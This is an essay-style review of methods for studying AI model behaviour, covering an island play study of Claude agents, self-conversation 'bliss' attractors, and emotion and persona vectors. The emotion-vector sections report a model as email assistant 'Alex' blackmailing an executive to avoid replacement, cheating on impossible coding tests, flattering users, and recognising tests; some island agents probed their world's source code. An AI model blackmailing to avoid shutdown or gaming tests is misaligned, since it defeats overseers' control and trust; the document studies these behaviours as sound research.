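| Development: how did the individual acquire it? | It pecks from hatching and its aim improves with practice | It met flattery in pre-training, and post-training may have strengthened the habit |
| Function: how does it help survival and reproduction? | The parent brings up food | Raters may have preferred flattering replies, so training reinforced them |
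| Evolution: how did it arise in the lineage? | Related gulls beg in similar ways | Earlier models from the same developer also flattered |

Iyad Rahwan and colleagues adapted these questions to machines in "Machine behaviour", a 2019 article in *Nature*. They argued that scientists should observe how AI systems behave in their environments, as ethologists do with animals, instead of leaving the subject to the engineers who build them.

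The question about mechanism transfers best to language models, because researchers can inspect and alter their activations. The question about development is more complicated. A chick grows and learns in one continuous life, but a model's weights stay fixed after training while its context window and any notes it keeps go on changing. A habit learned in training can appear in any conversation, but one that comes from notes disappears when someone deletes them.

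The other two questions don't apply well to models. Models don't reproduce, and developers decide which ones to keep partly on price and speed, so a habit may survive only because nobody removed it. Descent is also unclear, because a new model may inherit none of its predecessor's weights and may learn habits from text that a competitor's model wrote. Two models may share a habit because their developers bought the same data, whereas two related gull species that share a display probably inherited it from a common ancestor.

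### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied what a capable agent does without a task. They connected Claude Opus 4.7, running in the coding assistant Claude Code, to a body on a simulated island and gave it a folder for notes. The island had raised platforms, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received the name, shape and position of every object only as text, and it could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place and throw things.

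Thirteen agents started from the same state and ran for 30 hours each. Every hour, the controlling program cleared the context window and reset the island, so only an agent's notes carried over.

The runs soon diverged. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. Agent 9 went bowling with the rock and used the ring as a basketball hoop. After losing the ring in the sea, it built a heart of cubes as a memorial to it. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It made pictures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat.

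Agent 12's notes seem to explain behaviour that an observer might naturally call artistic or timid. The agent had recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts the body only about two centimetres, and it advised its future self that "Climbing is a dead end". Other agents climbed the same platforms by jumping. All thirteen agents had the same weights, so differences between models can't explain why they behaved differently. Small accidents early in a run apparently became lasting habits once an agent had written them down.

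### How the researchers coded activity and play

The ethogram contains 25 activities in five categories: building, ground patterns, sport, climbing and experiments. Three further categories cover editing notes, resting and failures of the AI service. Claude Opus 4.7 read the transcript of each hour, divided it into spans of at least five minutes and gave each span one label. This is focal sampling with a complete record, which human observers can rarely achieve. However, the five-minute minimum meant that the labeller had to count anything shorter as part of a neighbouring activity.

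The labeller also had to check that its spans left no gaps and that every label came from the list. Neither check could show whether a span labelled "experiment" was one. The simulator provided a better check for some results. For example, it confirmed that all eight agents whose notes mentioned climbing the Spire had climbed it. However, Cloos and colleagues don't report how well the labeller agreed with a human observer, and the labeller was the same model as the subject. It would take little work to have two people code a few dozen of the recorded hours and calculate a kappa.

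To decide whether any of this was play, the researchers looked for four signatures drawn from theorists such as the historian Johan Huizinga and the biologist Gordon Burghardt. A playing agent sets itself unnecessary rules, returns to old activities in new forms, treats objects as something they are not, and pursues goals for their own sake without being strongly attached to them. One agent hopped around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. Another laid out a clock face and, at 16:00, stood where the hour hand should be. Because these signatures describe only behaviour, they don't establish whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

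An AI judge searched each run for episodes with at least one signature. Its instructions excluded talk without bodily action and allowed it to report no episodes. It found 682 episodes in 23 runs, averaging about 38 per run for Claude, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5. In a separate comparison of three Claude models, with model names removed from the transcripts, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on each signature. Each score is a sum over episodes, so a busier agent gets a higher score even if its episodes are no more playful.

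The criteria for play are also broad. An episode qualifies if the agent alters or abandons a goal it had set itself, so a person who gave up on tidying the garage would also count as playing. The study already includes transcripts that could serve as a control, because Cloos and colleagues later gave agents one-hour tasks on the same island, such as building as many five-cube towers as possible. If the judge found just as many episodes per hour in those transcripts, the signatures would reflect something common to all of the model's activity.

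### What 200 conversations with a copy look like

A conversation between two copies of one model is an even barer setting. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Kyle Fish says he was struck by how similar the conversations were when he first let copies of Claude talk freely. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the pattern that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In over 90 per cent of conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points.

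For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic ran 200 such conversations per model, each 30 turns long. They opened with variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table gives the percentages from the card's text, with a dash where the text has none.

| Model | Most common topic | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
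| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji, 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange was a performance, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Its own uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to finish, 55% |

In this study, bliss meant long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview averaged 37, and Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2.

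The largest differences between models are far greater than chance would produce. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5 per cent of Mythos Preview's. The gap between 66 and 57 per cent could more easily be due to chance, since two models with the same underlying rate would differ that much about one time in sixteen. Anthropic doesn't say how it sorted the conversations by topic and ending, or whether a second rater agreed.

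Anthropic found no bliss endings in Claude models from the 4.5 generation onward, but other companies' models have also reached this state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* had copies of the same model exchange 60 messages, and several of the six models tested, each from a different company, reached the bliss state.

Anthropic describes the results as distinct "personalities", but adds that it is unclear when such patterns deserve that name and when they are just trained habits of style. Emoji use alone can't settle this, because a stable preference for the wave emoji predicts only further use of that emoji.

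Haiku 4.5's pattern is more interesting because it also appears in an unrelated setting. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and they also found that Haiku talked about the conversation itself. When they paired it with other models, its partners picked up the habit. Mythos Preview's difficulty with endings has a parallel too. Anthropic's staff noticed that it tried to end conversations with them earlier than they expected.

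Ko and Geiping's experiment is also a good test of repeatability. They converted each final reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then compared how far a model's endings were from its nearest neighbour's with how much the model's own endings varied. The ratio, based on squared distances, was above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The endings fell in similar regions when the researchers gave the models neutral roles or repeated selected debates. But a model's ending also depended on its partner, so a self-conversation shows how the model behaves with one particular partner, itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to pull away from its usual ending.

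### The setting and its cues

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when he couldn't see his questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners tensed while they counted the taps and relaxed slightly at the correct one, and Hans stopped when he saw them relax. Nobody had cheated, but Hans's skill was in reading posture rather than arithmetic.

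The island agents had many cues to read. One file described them as naturally curious and easily bored. The researchers removed it for five agents, shortened the other instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that the file didn't produce the behaviour. But the template for the agents' notes still included instructions to label hypotheses, weigh the evidence and say what would refute each one, which is close to an instruction to run experiments. Names such as "Spire" and "Peak" also strongly suggest climbing, and an agent that perceives the world only through text can't overlook them. Renaming every object "Entity" plus a number would show how much the names matter.

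The agents also often tried to stop. Each time, the program sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without hourly resets, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The experiment therefore shows what Claude does when a program keeps telling it to continue and clears its context window every hour. Animals don't need to be told to keep playing, so this weakens the claim that the agents pursued these activities for their own sake.

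The software around a model can also affect its behavior. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the five Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, with different default instructions, so either the model or the assistant could be responsible. If the researchers based their list of activities (the ethogram) mainly on watching Claude, the list would also make other models look less varied than they are. Running all three models in the same assistant would remove the first problem, and compiling a new ethogram for each model would help with the second.

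Animals often get used to a quiet observer over time, but a language model may work out from a single file name that it is being observed. In early runs, some island agents inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began to write notes about what it was testing. Others read the source code of their world or came across parallel runs. Cloos and colleagues then sealed off each agent's files and network access, which removed the obvious clues. An agent could still suspect an experiment without writing so, since a bare island with a restocked supply of cubes is itself suspicious. Detecting an unwritten suspicion would require measurements inside the model.

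### Morgan's canon and a subject that writes English

The Victorian naturalist George Romanes explained animals' behaviour by imagining what he would do in their place. As Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) recount in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, C. Lloyd Morgan responded with what is now called Morgan's canon, the rule that researchers should not attribute behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. The paper also includes the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning that researchers may fail to find an ability because their test is flawed.

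The canon favours a simple explanation of the bliss endings that Ko and Geiping mention. Each copy may respond to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth. If every message were 10 per cent warmer than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as warm as the first, even if the model had no interest in spirituality. This explains why a bias too slight to notice in one reply could dominate the end of a long conversation, but not why the warmth took a cosmic form.

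The canon needs some adjustment for the island agents. Human-like words would be astonishing from an animal, but a language model learned to produce them in pre-training, so writing like a curious explorer is one of the lower explanations. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't account for all of the behaviour, because the island was new and the agents acquired knowledge that helped them later. Six agents discovered that throwing a cube in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the researchers didn't know their simulator allowed. This is strong evidence of exploration, but it is also compatible with a network that writes an explorer character and solves the character's problems competently. The difference between being an explorer and writing one matters for predicting behaviour only if the character changes easily.

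The researchers consider themselves better placed than ethologists because their subjects reason in English. This helps, but it can also mislead an observer into coding the commentary instead of the behaviour. Agent 10 announced that it had juggled two cubes for ten cycles and called the technique "bulletproof". It then tried 50 cycles and finished in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. It had been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go, so an observer who had read only its notes up to then would have recorded juggling that never happened. The agent noticed the mistake, withdrew the record and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

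Make-believe is the signature most exposed to this problem. An observer might see twelve cubes in a circle as a clock, a mandala or a tidy pile, depending on what the agent writes about them. One remedy is to have one observer code the recorded movements with all the text hidden, and another code the full transcript. When the two agree, the movements alone support the finding. Otherwise, it depends on the agent's own account, which has the same weaknesses as any other self-report.

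### Copies, replays and edited memories

Cloos and colleagues could start thirteen identical agents from the same morning, which no field biologist can do with animals. Their simulator also recorded every movement, so other researchers can replay any moment from any angle. The runs cost about $8,000 in total.

They could also edit what an agent knew. Agent 2 had noted that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this, the number of five-cube towers it built in an hour fell from six to two on average, while its scores on three other tasks stayed the same. Agent 7 believed it had to stack cubes by throwing them, and erasing this false belief made its towers taller. Each comparison used five runs of each version of one agent, so it is weak evidence about agents in general, but it identifies a cause far more directly than observation. The same method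 could test the explanation for agent 12. The simulator can save and resume a run, so researchers could delete the agent's note about jumping and see whether it still spends the following hours drawing sailboats.

Cherep and colleagues want tests of this kind to become a normal part of evaluating AI, because different conduct can lead to the same result. One negotiator may win a discount by listening and another by making threats, and a record of discounts wouldn't show the difference. Similarly, one coding agent may fix a bug while another hard-codes the answers the tests expect, and both pass.

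They put this formally. Let *M* be the score on a task and *φ* the property of interest, such as caution. If two agents can have the same *M* but different *φ*, *M* does not identify *φ*. A behavioural test, *B*, uses the record of actions and must give different results whenever *φ* differs.

A useful test must also give the same result for agents that share the property being tested. A complete transcript would satisfy the definition, because agents that behave differently leave different transcripts, but two equally cautious agents would also leave different transcripts if they used different emoji. This second requirement is what makes validity difficult to achieve.

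Their practical proposals are stronger than the definition. In earlier work, Cherep and colleagues intercepted the pages of a shopping website and changed one feature at a time, such as the price, the rating or a persuasive nudge. AI agents were far more sensitive than people to all of these changes. Like Tinbergen with his cardboard gulls, the researchers made controlled changes to something the subject would normally encounter, and they did so in a setting where people use agents.

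Cherep and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate the agent in its environment, and the island results support them. Calling Claude Opus 4.7 playful would overstate those results, because Cloos and colleagues didn't test whether the behaviour carries over to other work. They tested whether experience on the island helped with later tasks there, and for most tasks it did. A direct test would be to give the same model a long coding job with a clear end point and several hours to spare, then record whether it stops, invents something to do in its own folder, or starts changing files that nobody asked it to touch.

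## Interpretability: emotion vectors inside Claude

Interpretability researchers examine a model's activations for states that its words and actions may not reveal. The most detailed such study of emotion, Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), identified directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for 171 emotion words. Adding the "desperate" direction made the model far more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a programming task.

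### How to make, read and add a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that the next layer works on. Many concepts correspond to a particular combination of these numbers, called a direction, while a single number seldom stands for a concept.

Suppose a network's activation consisted of only three numbers. Researchers run stories about desperate characters through the network and get an average activation of (4, 3, 6). The average over stories about all emotions is (1, −1, 4). The difference, (3, 4, 2), points from emotional stories in general towards desperate ones. If the third number also varies a lot in neutral text, perhaps with how formal the writing is, that part of the difference may have nothing to do with emotion, so the researchers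 set it to zero, which leaves (3, 4, 0). They divide this by its length, 5, to get the vector for desperation, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

To measure new text, researchers multiply each number in a token's activation by the matching number in the vector and add up the results, which is called a dot product. With the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), a token with the activation (2, 1, 7) gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 7 = 2.0. A token with the activation (−1, 0, 7) gives −0.6, so it has less of whatever the vector represents. Measuring activations this way is called probing.

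In steering, the researchers add a multiple of the vector to the network's activations while it is running. If activations have an average length of 10, steering at a strength of 0.05 adds 0.5 times the vector, or (0.3, 0.4, 0). The first token's activation becomes (2.3, 1.4, 7), its reading rises from 2.0 to 2.5, and the later layers use the altered activation. A negative strength subtracts the vector. Probing can show that the network contains information about desperation, but steering is needed to show that changing this information changes the model's behavior.

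Sofroniew and colleagues followed the same steps on a much larger scale. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The model was told not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms. In one of the "desperate" stories, a man with unpaid rent refreshes his bank account every hour and takes his games console to a pawn shop. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in activations on neutral dialogues. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

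### Checks on new text

The researchers first tested the vectors on a large collection of documents and conversations that had not been used to make them. The passages with the highest readings for each vector matched its label. They also wrote 12 messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user who had just received an eviction notice, and the vectors for the implied emotions activated.

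The vectors' arrangement also resembles human judgments of emotions. The vectors vary most along a dimension that corresponds to how pleasant an emotion is (a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings), and second most along one that corresponds to how intense it is (0.66). This did not surprise the researchers, who expected that a much simpler analysis of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show the same structure.

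In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used a simpler method, static word vectors, to identify 12 emotions in stories written under the same ban on naming them. Static word vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, based on which other words it tends to appear near. Barenholtz averaged these over all the words in a story, ignoring their order. Given a story about the target emotion and a story about a different one, the method ranked the first higher 84 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if none of them contains the word "grief", so the ban doesn't rule out the possibility that an emotion vector just tracks vocabulary.

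Other tests in the Claude study are harder to explain that way. In one, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" reading rose in the later layers, although the rest of the message stayed cheerful. In another test, early layers responded similarly to a user who was feeling an emotion and one who was *not* feeling it, but in later layers the reading for the second user fell to almost nothing. An average of word vectors can't do this, because adding "not" shifts the average by the same amount whichever emotion follows it.

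Barenholtz makes no claim about steering, which word averages can't imitate. The strongest evidence that the vectors matter comes from there.

### What steering did to behaviour

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that the chief technology officer will replace it in seven minutes and is having an affair. In the programming test, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution can. The test lists all increase in regular steps, so the model can cheat by using a formula for the sum instead of adding up the numbers. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the officer in one version of the first test and how often it cheated in the second.

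| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added (0.05) | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted (0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added (0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted (0.05) | 66% | 100% |

Sofroniew and colleagues ran each blackmail prompt 50 times when they compared readings with behaviour. If the rates in the table also come from 50 runs, the increase from 22 to 72 per cent is from 11 runs to 36, which is much too large to be chance.

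The result also held across seven impossible programming tasks. The overall cheating rate rose from about 5 per cent with the "desperate" vector subtracted at strength 0.1 to about 70 per cent with it added at the same strength.

The model that blackmailed was an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone in it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the released model would blackmail someone.

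Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding a little anger made blackmail more common. With a lot of added anger, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten the officer with. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral doubts. Adding "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail.

The researchers found that adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. In one example, a user believed that his paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model suggested he test this by painting something specific and dated. With the "loving" vector added, it told him that his art "connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding".

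In a final experiment, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities with a high "blissful" reading tended to score well (a correlation of 0.71), and those with a high "hostile" reading tended to score badly (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been choosing an activity half the time, it would choose it 77 per cent of the time after a gain of 212 points and 15 per cent of the time after a loss of 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors more strongly associated with preference also tended to have larger effects when added (a correlation of 0.85).

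### Three cases from the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic also used emotion vectors in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The "desperate" reading rose while the model repeatedly failed to prove the inequality that has no proof, and again during its 847 tries with the broken tool. The researchers also found a common pattern in the emotion readings across 40 cases of "answer thrashing", in which a model keeps writing a different answer from the one its reasoning has reached, notices the error and tries again.

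These findings are all correlations. As attempts fail, the context window fills with text about failure, and a vector made from stories about desperate people may respond to that text without affecting what the model does next. In the broken-tool case, the model had also written comments about getting desperate, so part of the reading may reflect words it had already produced. The 40 cases of thrashing make it less likely that someone picked one striking transcript, but they don't show what the pattern causes.

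Researchers could test whether desperation contributed to the false proof of the inequality by stopping the transcript just before the proof, subtracting the "desperate" vector, and letting the model continue 50 times. If it admitted failure much more often than in 50 continuations without steering, desperation would be part of the reason for the false proof. The cheating experiments on Sonnet 4.5 make that result plausible, but they involved a different model and different tasks. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes intervening on Mythos Preview by inhibiting its internal representations of being tested.

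### Is "desperate" the right word?

The researchers chose the labels from a list of human emotion words before they looked inside the network. A vector made from stories about desperation will also contain whatever else those stories have in common, such as urgency, lack of money or a goal that is getting harder to reach. The "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely.

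The "desperate" vector's activity in use suggests that urgency is a large part of what it represents. Its activation rose during a long coding session when the model registered that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. It was also very high when the model urged a suicidal user to call a helpline. A paramedic might speak with the same urgency without being desperate.

Researchers could test this by making another vector from stories about people who work calmly under time pressure, such as surgeons or bomb disposal officers. If adding this vector increased blackmail as much as adding the "desperate" vector does, "urgent" would be the better name. If it didn't, the result would be strong support for the label "desperate". Outsiders can't run this test on Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic doesn't give them access to its activations, but they can run it on models whose weights are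 public. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues have begun to study emotion vectors in such models (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, 2026).

### Whose emotion is it?

During the blackmail test, activation of the "desperate" vector first jumped when the model read an email in which the technology officer begged a colleague to keep his secret. It rose again when the model, as Alex, worked out how little time it had left. The same vector responded first to a character the model was reading about and then to the character it was writing as.

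Sofroniew and colleagues examined this more systematically by taking readings at the end of a user's message and again just before the reply, in conversations where the two speakers should feel differently. The two sets of readings were almost uncorrelated (0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional tone well (0.87), and those from the user's message did so less well (0.59). So the vectors distinguish what the user expresses from what the Assistant is about to express.

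However, the researchers found no vectors reserved for the Assistant. Using dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion, they made separate vectors for the person speaking and the person listening. The two sets pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but it made no difference which speaker was the human and which was the AI, or whether the two were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". When the researchers steered the model with the vector for an angry listener, it apologised. An emotion vector can therefore be strongly active on the Assistant's words when the emotion belongs to someone else. For example, the "guilty" vector was strongly active while the model wrote a monologue for a fictional AI that had developed its own goals.

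This limits how developers can use the readings. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that a spike in desperation or panic could serve as an early warning of misconduct. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment from Stanford, goes further and concludes that "psychiatric monitoring and intervention" can usefully be applied to language models. But an alarm set to detect desperation would also go off when the model is talking a user out of suicide. A developer would need to measure how many such false alarms occur for each real one in ordinary use.

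### Hidden emotions

Emotion vectors offer a way to test the psychiatrist's claim that Claude suppresses distress. The cheating experiment shows that the model's words aren't enough to test it. When researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the model wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before it cheated. When they added the "desperate" vector, it could cheat just as readily while its reasoning stayed composed and methodical. So an internal state can change a model's behavior without leaving any trace in its text, at least when researchers have induced the state.

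Sofroniew and colleagues looked for naturally arising concealed emotions using dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and shows another. In one, someone who desperately needed a promotion calmly tells a coworker that the colleague who got it will do well. The vectors made from these dialogues activate when the situation implies an emotion that nobody expresses. The anger vector was active when the model answered users' insults politely and when it drafted the blackmail email in professional language.

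The researchers concluded that these vectors represent the act of deflecting an emotion. The steering results are evidence against interpreting them as suppressed emotion. Adding the vector for deflected anger made a furious character say he was only hurt, and adding the one for deflected fear made a frightened man insist that he was "not afraid of anything". The vectors also had little or no effect on the rate of blackmail, which a vector for hidden anger should have increased. An assessor who found one of them active would have evidence that the model was writing a composed answer to a provocation, but this would already be visible in the text.

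### How steering might mislead

Adding a vector disturbs everything the later layers compute, so it may change behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the emotion. The experiment on preferences is open to this objection because it used a strength of 0.5, ten times the strength in the table. At 0.3, adding "blissful" made the model describe defrauding old people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it described spreading happiness and no longer mentioned fraud. The model may have chosen such activities more often because it no longer recognised what they were.

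The blackmail and cheating results are more convincing. Equal amounts of "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, so general disruption can't be the explanation. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect can't depend only on how pleasant the emotion is. When the researchers steered the model and asked, "What just happened?", it did not recount events from the stories used to derive the vectors, which suggests that the vectors don't carry those plots. And with "desperate" added, the model could cheat while using calm language, so the vector probably doesn't work just by inserting anxious words that the model then acts consistently with.

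The vector may instead change how the model understands the situation, for example by making it overlook other ways to avoid being replaced. Researchers could test this by asking the steered model, based on the emails, who can stop the replacement, how much time is left and what else Alex could do. If blackmail increased but the answers stayed the same, the vector would be affecting the decision, whereas different answers would mean it was at least partly affecting the model's understanding.

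### From a passing state to a disposition

Emotion vector readings follow whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. If the Assistant writes a story, the readings track the characters' emotions, and they may return to the Assistant's when the story ends. By contrast, a person who gets terrible news in the morning is still sad at lunch, even while reading something funny.

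Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting signal by training a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, including when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. Its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 per cent across types of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. The researchers note that a lasting state could exist in a form their methods miss. The network might also not need one, because at each new token it can draw on everything in the context window to recover the emotion when it matters.

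*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper about Aristotle's idea of a disposition, similarly describes the best current evidence as concerning emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

The effect of post-training comes closest to a disposition in the Claude study. The researchers compared readings taken just before the reply in the pre-trained network and in the finished model. Post-training raised the readings for "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective", and lowered those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes on neutral prompts had a correlation of 0.90 with those on emotionally difficult ones. When a user called the finished model basically perfect, it replied that such praise "actually makes me a bit uncomfortable".

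The shift appears across many different prompts, as one would expect from a disposition. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also shown that the shift lasts through long conversations and predicts something other than tone, such as whether a gloomy model gives up on difficult tasks sooner.

### Friedman and Duede: why internal states need behaviour

Most of the tests above depend on behaviour at some point. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that this is unavoidable. The paper mainly concerns beliefs, desires and intentions, and its argument about belief has five steps.

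1. To find beliefs in a model, researchers list what beliefs do, then look for an internal state that does the same. One such list, from Herrmann and Levinstein, requires the state to be generally accurate, to fit with other such states, to occur across many subjects and to guide what the model writes.
2. Other mental states can meet these requirements. A defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent and base all her arguments on it, whether or not she believes it.
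3. Belief and acceptance differ in how they vary. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake.
4. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false shows that some state goes with the labels. It doesn't show how that state responds to evidence or to stakes.
5. Researchers therefore have to observe behaviour in many settings before they can say which state they have found.

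A probe for truth might instead be detecting what most people believe, since the two usually coincide. The same problem arises with "desperate" and "urgent".

Friedman and Duede then argue that research should start from behaviour. They propose varying a model's training, standing instructions, prompt, tools and the contents of its context window. They borrow an example from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Krakauer and colleagues also describe fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists had been testing the fish with signals that covered the whole body. These signals turned out to resemble communication from other fish. The scientists tried the narrower signals that prey produce only after watching the fish hunt, and they then discovered a filtering mechanism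 they would otherwise have missed.

Critics can best reply by challenging the fourth step. It is true of a single probe on a single set of sentences, but interpretability researchers can also change the evidence or the stakes, take a reading each time, and see whether the state varies like a belief or like an acceptance. They can also alter the state and see what follows. Behaviour alone is ambiguous too. In the case of composed cheating, nothing in the transcript showed that the "desperate" vector was pushing the model to cheat, so an observer who had only the text could not have told this case from one in which the model cheated for some other reason.

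This reply weakens the claim that behaviour should be studied first, but not the claim that it must be studied. Sofroniew and colleagues learned what the "desperate" vector does by counting blackmail emails and false solutions. Without those counts, they would have known only that the vector is associated with a certain kind of story. Friedman and Duede accept that internal mechanisms are worth studying, but doubt that this work will provide the largest part of the explanation. The experiments so far don't settle whether it will.

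### Reading traits from activations

Emotions come and go within a conversation, so measuring character requires vectors for traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts from two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trait, they gave the model opposite instructions, such as to be as malicious as possible or to be kind, and had it answer the same questions under both. They took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the trait's vector.

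Persona vector readings taken just before a reply predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.83. These figures aren't comparable with the average correlation of 0.09 that Contreras found between models' answers about themselves and human ratings of their conduct. Chen and colleagues produced most of the variation by telling the model how strongly to show the trait, so the prompt affected both the reading and the reply. Serapio-García and colleagues' comparison of questionnaires with social media updates had the same weakness. Within a single type of prompt, the persona vectors predicted the replies less well.

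The same researchers also studied further training, which is more relevant to lasting traits. They trained models on different sets of flawed examples, such as wrong medical advice, and measured how far each model's activations had moved along each vector. The shift correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the corresponding trait afterwards. Training had changed the weights and the model had no instructions on how to behave, so the vector was measuring something closer to a disposition. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports the general approach by showing that the further a model's activations had moved from its Assistant persona, the more likely it was to give harmful answers.

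These studies don't show that activations predict behaviour better than questionnaires do, because they didn't compare the two on the same models. A fair test would use a few dozen versions of one network, each with slightly different further training. Researchers would give every version a balanced questionnaire, record its activations while it answered ordinary requests, and then count how often it flattered users or invented facts in new conversations. They would then compare how well the questionnaire and the activations predicted those counts. The activations should also predict them better than a simple rating of the model's replies to the ordinary requests, since anyone who can record the activations can also read the replies.

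The contest needs versions of one network because readings from unrelated networks have no common scale. The first number in one model's activations does not correspond to the first number in another's, and a "sycophancy" reading of 2.0 may be high for Qwen and low for Llama. Psychometricians would say the measure lacks invariance. To compare Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, Sofroniew and colleagues had to assume that the vectors kept their meaning, which is reasonable for two stages of one network. For now, trait vectors are better suited to detecting that a model has changed since last month than to deciding which of two companies' models is more honest.

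## What would count as expertise in a model's psychology

Few psychiatrists or programmers can both record a network's activations and conduct a clinical interview, and someone with either skill can still be wrong about what a language model will do. When a company announces that an expert has assessed its model, readers need to know what that person is an expert in.

### Credentials, methods and correct judgements

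An expert may be someone with a credential, someone who knows a method, or someone whose judgements usually prove right. A good structural engineer is an expert in all three senses, since she has a licence, knows how to calculate loads, and designs bridges that stay up.

Someone can hold a credential or know a method without being able to assess a language model validly. A licence to practise psychiatry shows that examiners approved of the holder's knowledge of patients, not of language models. Knowledge of a method transfers better, since Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters in the same way whether they are classifying patients or chatbots. But a psychometrician can correctly carry out a factor analysis on answers that reflect little more than a model's tendency to pick high numbers.

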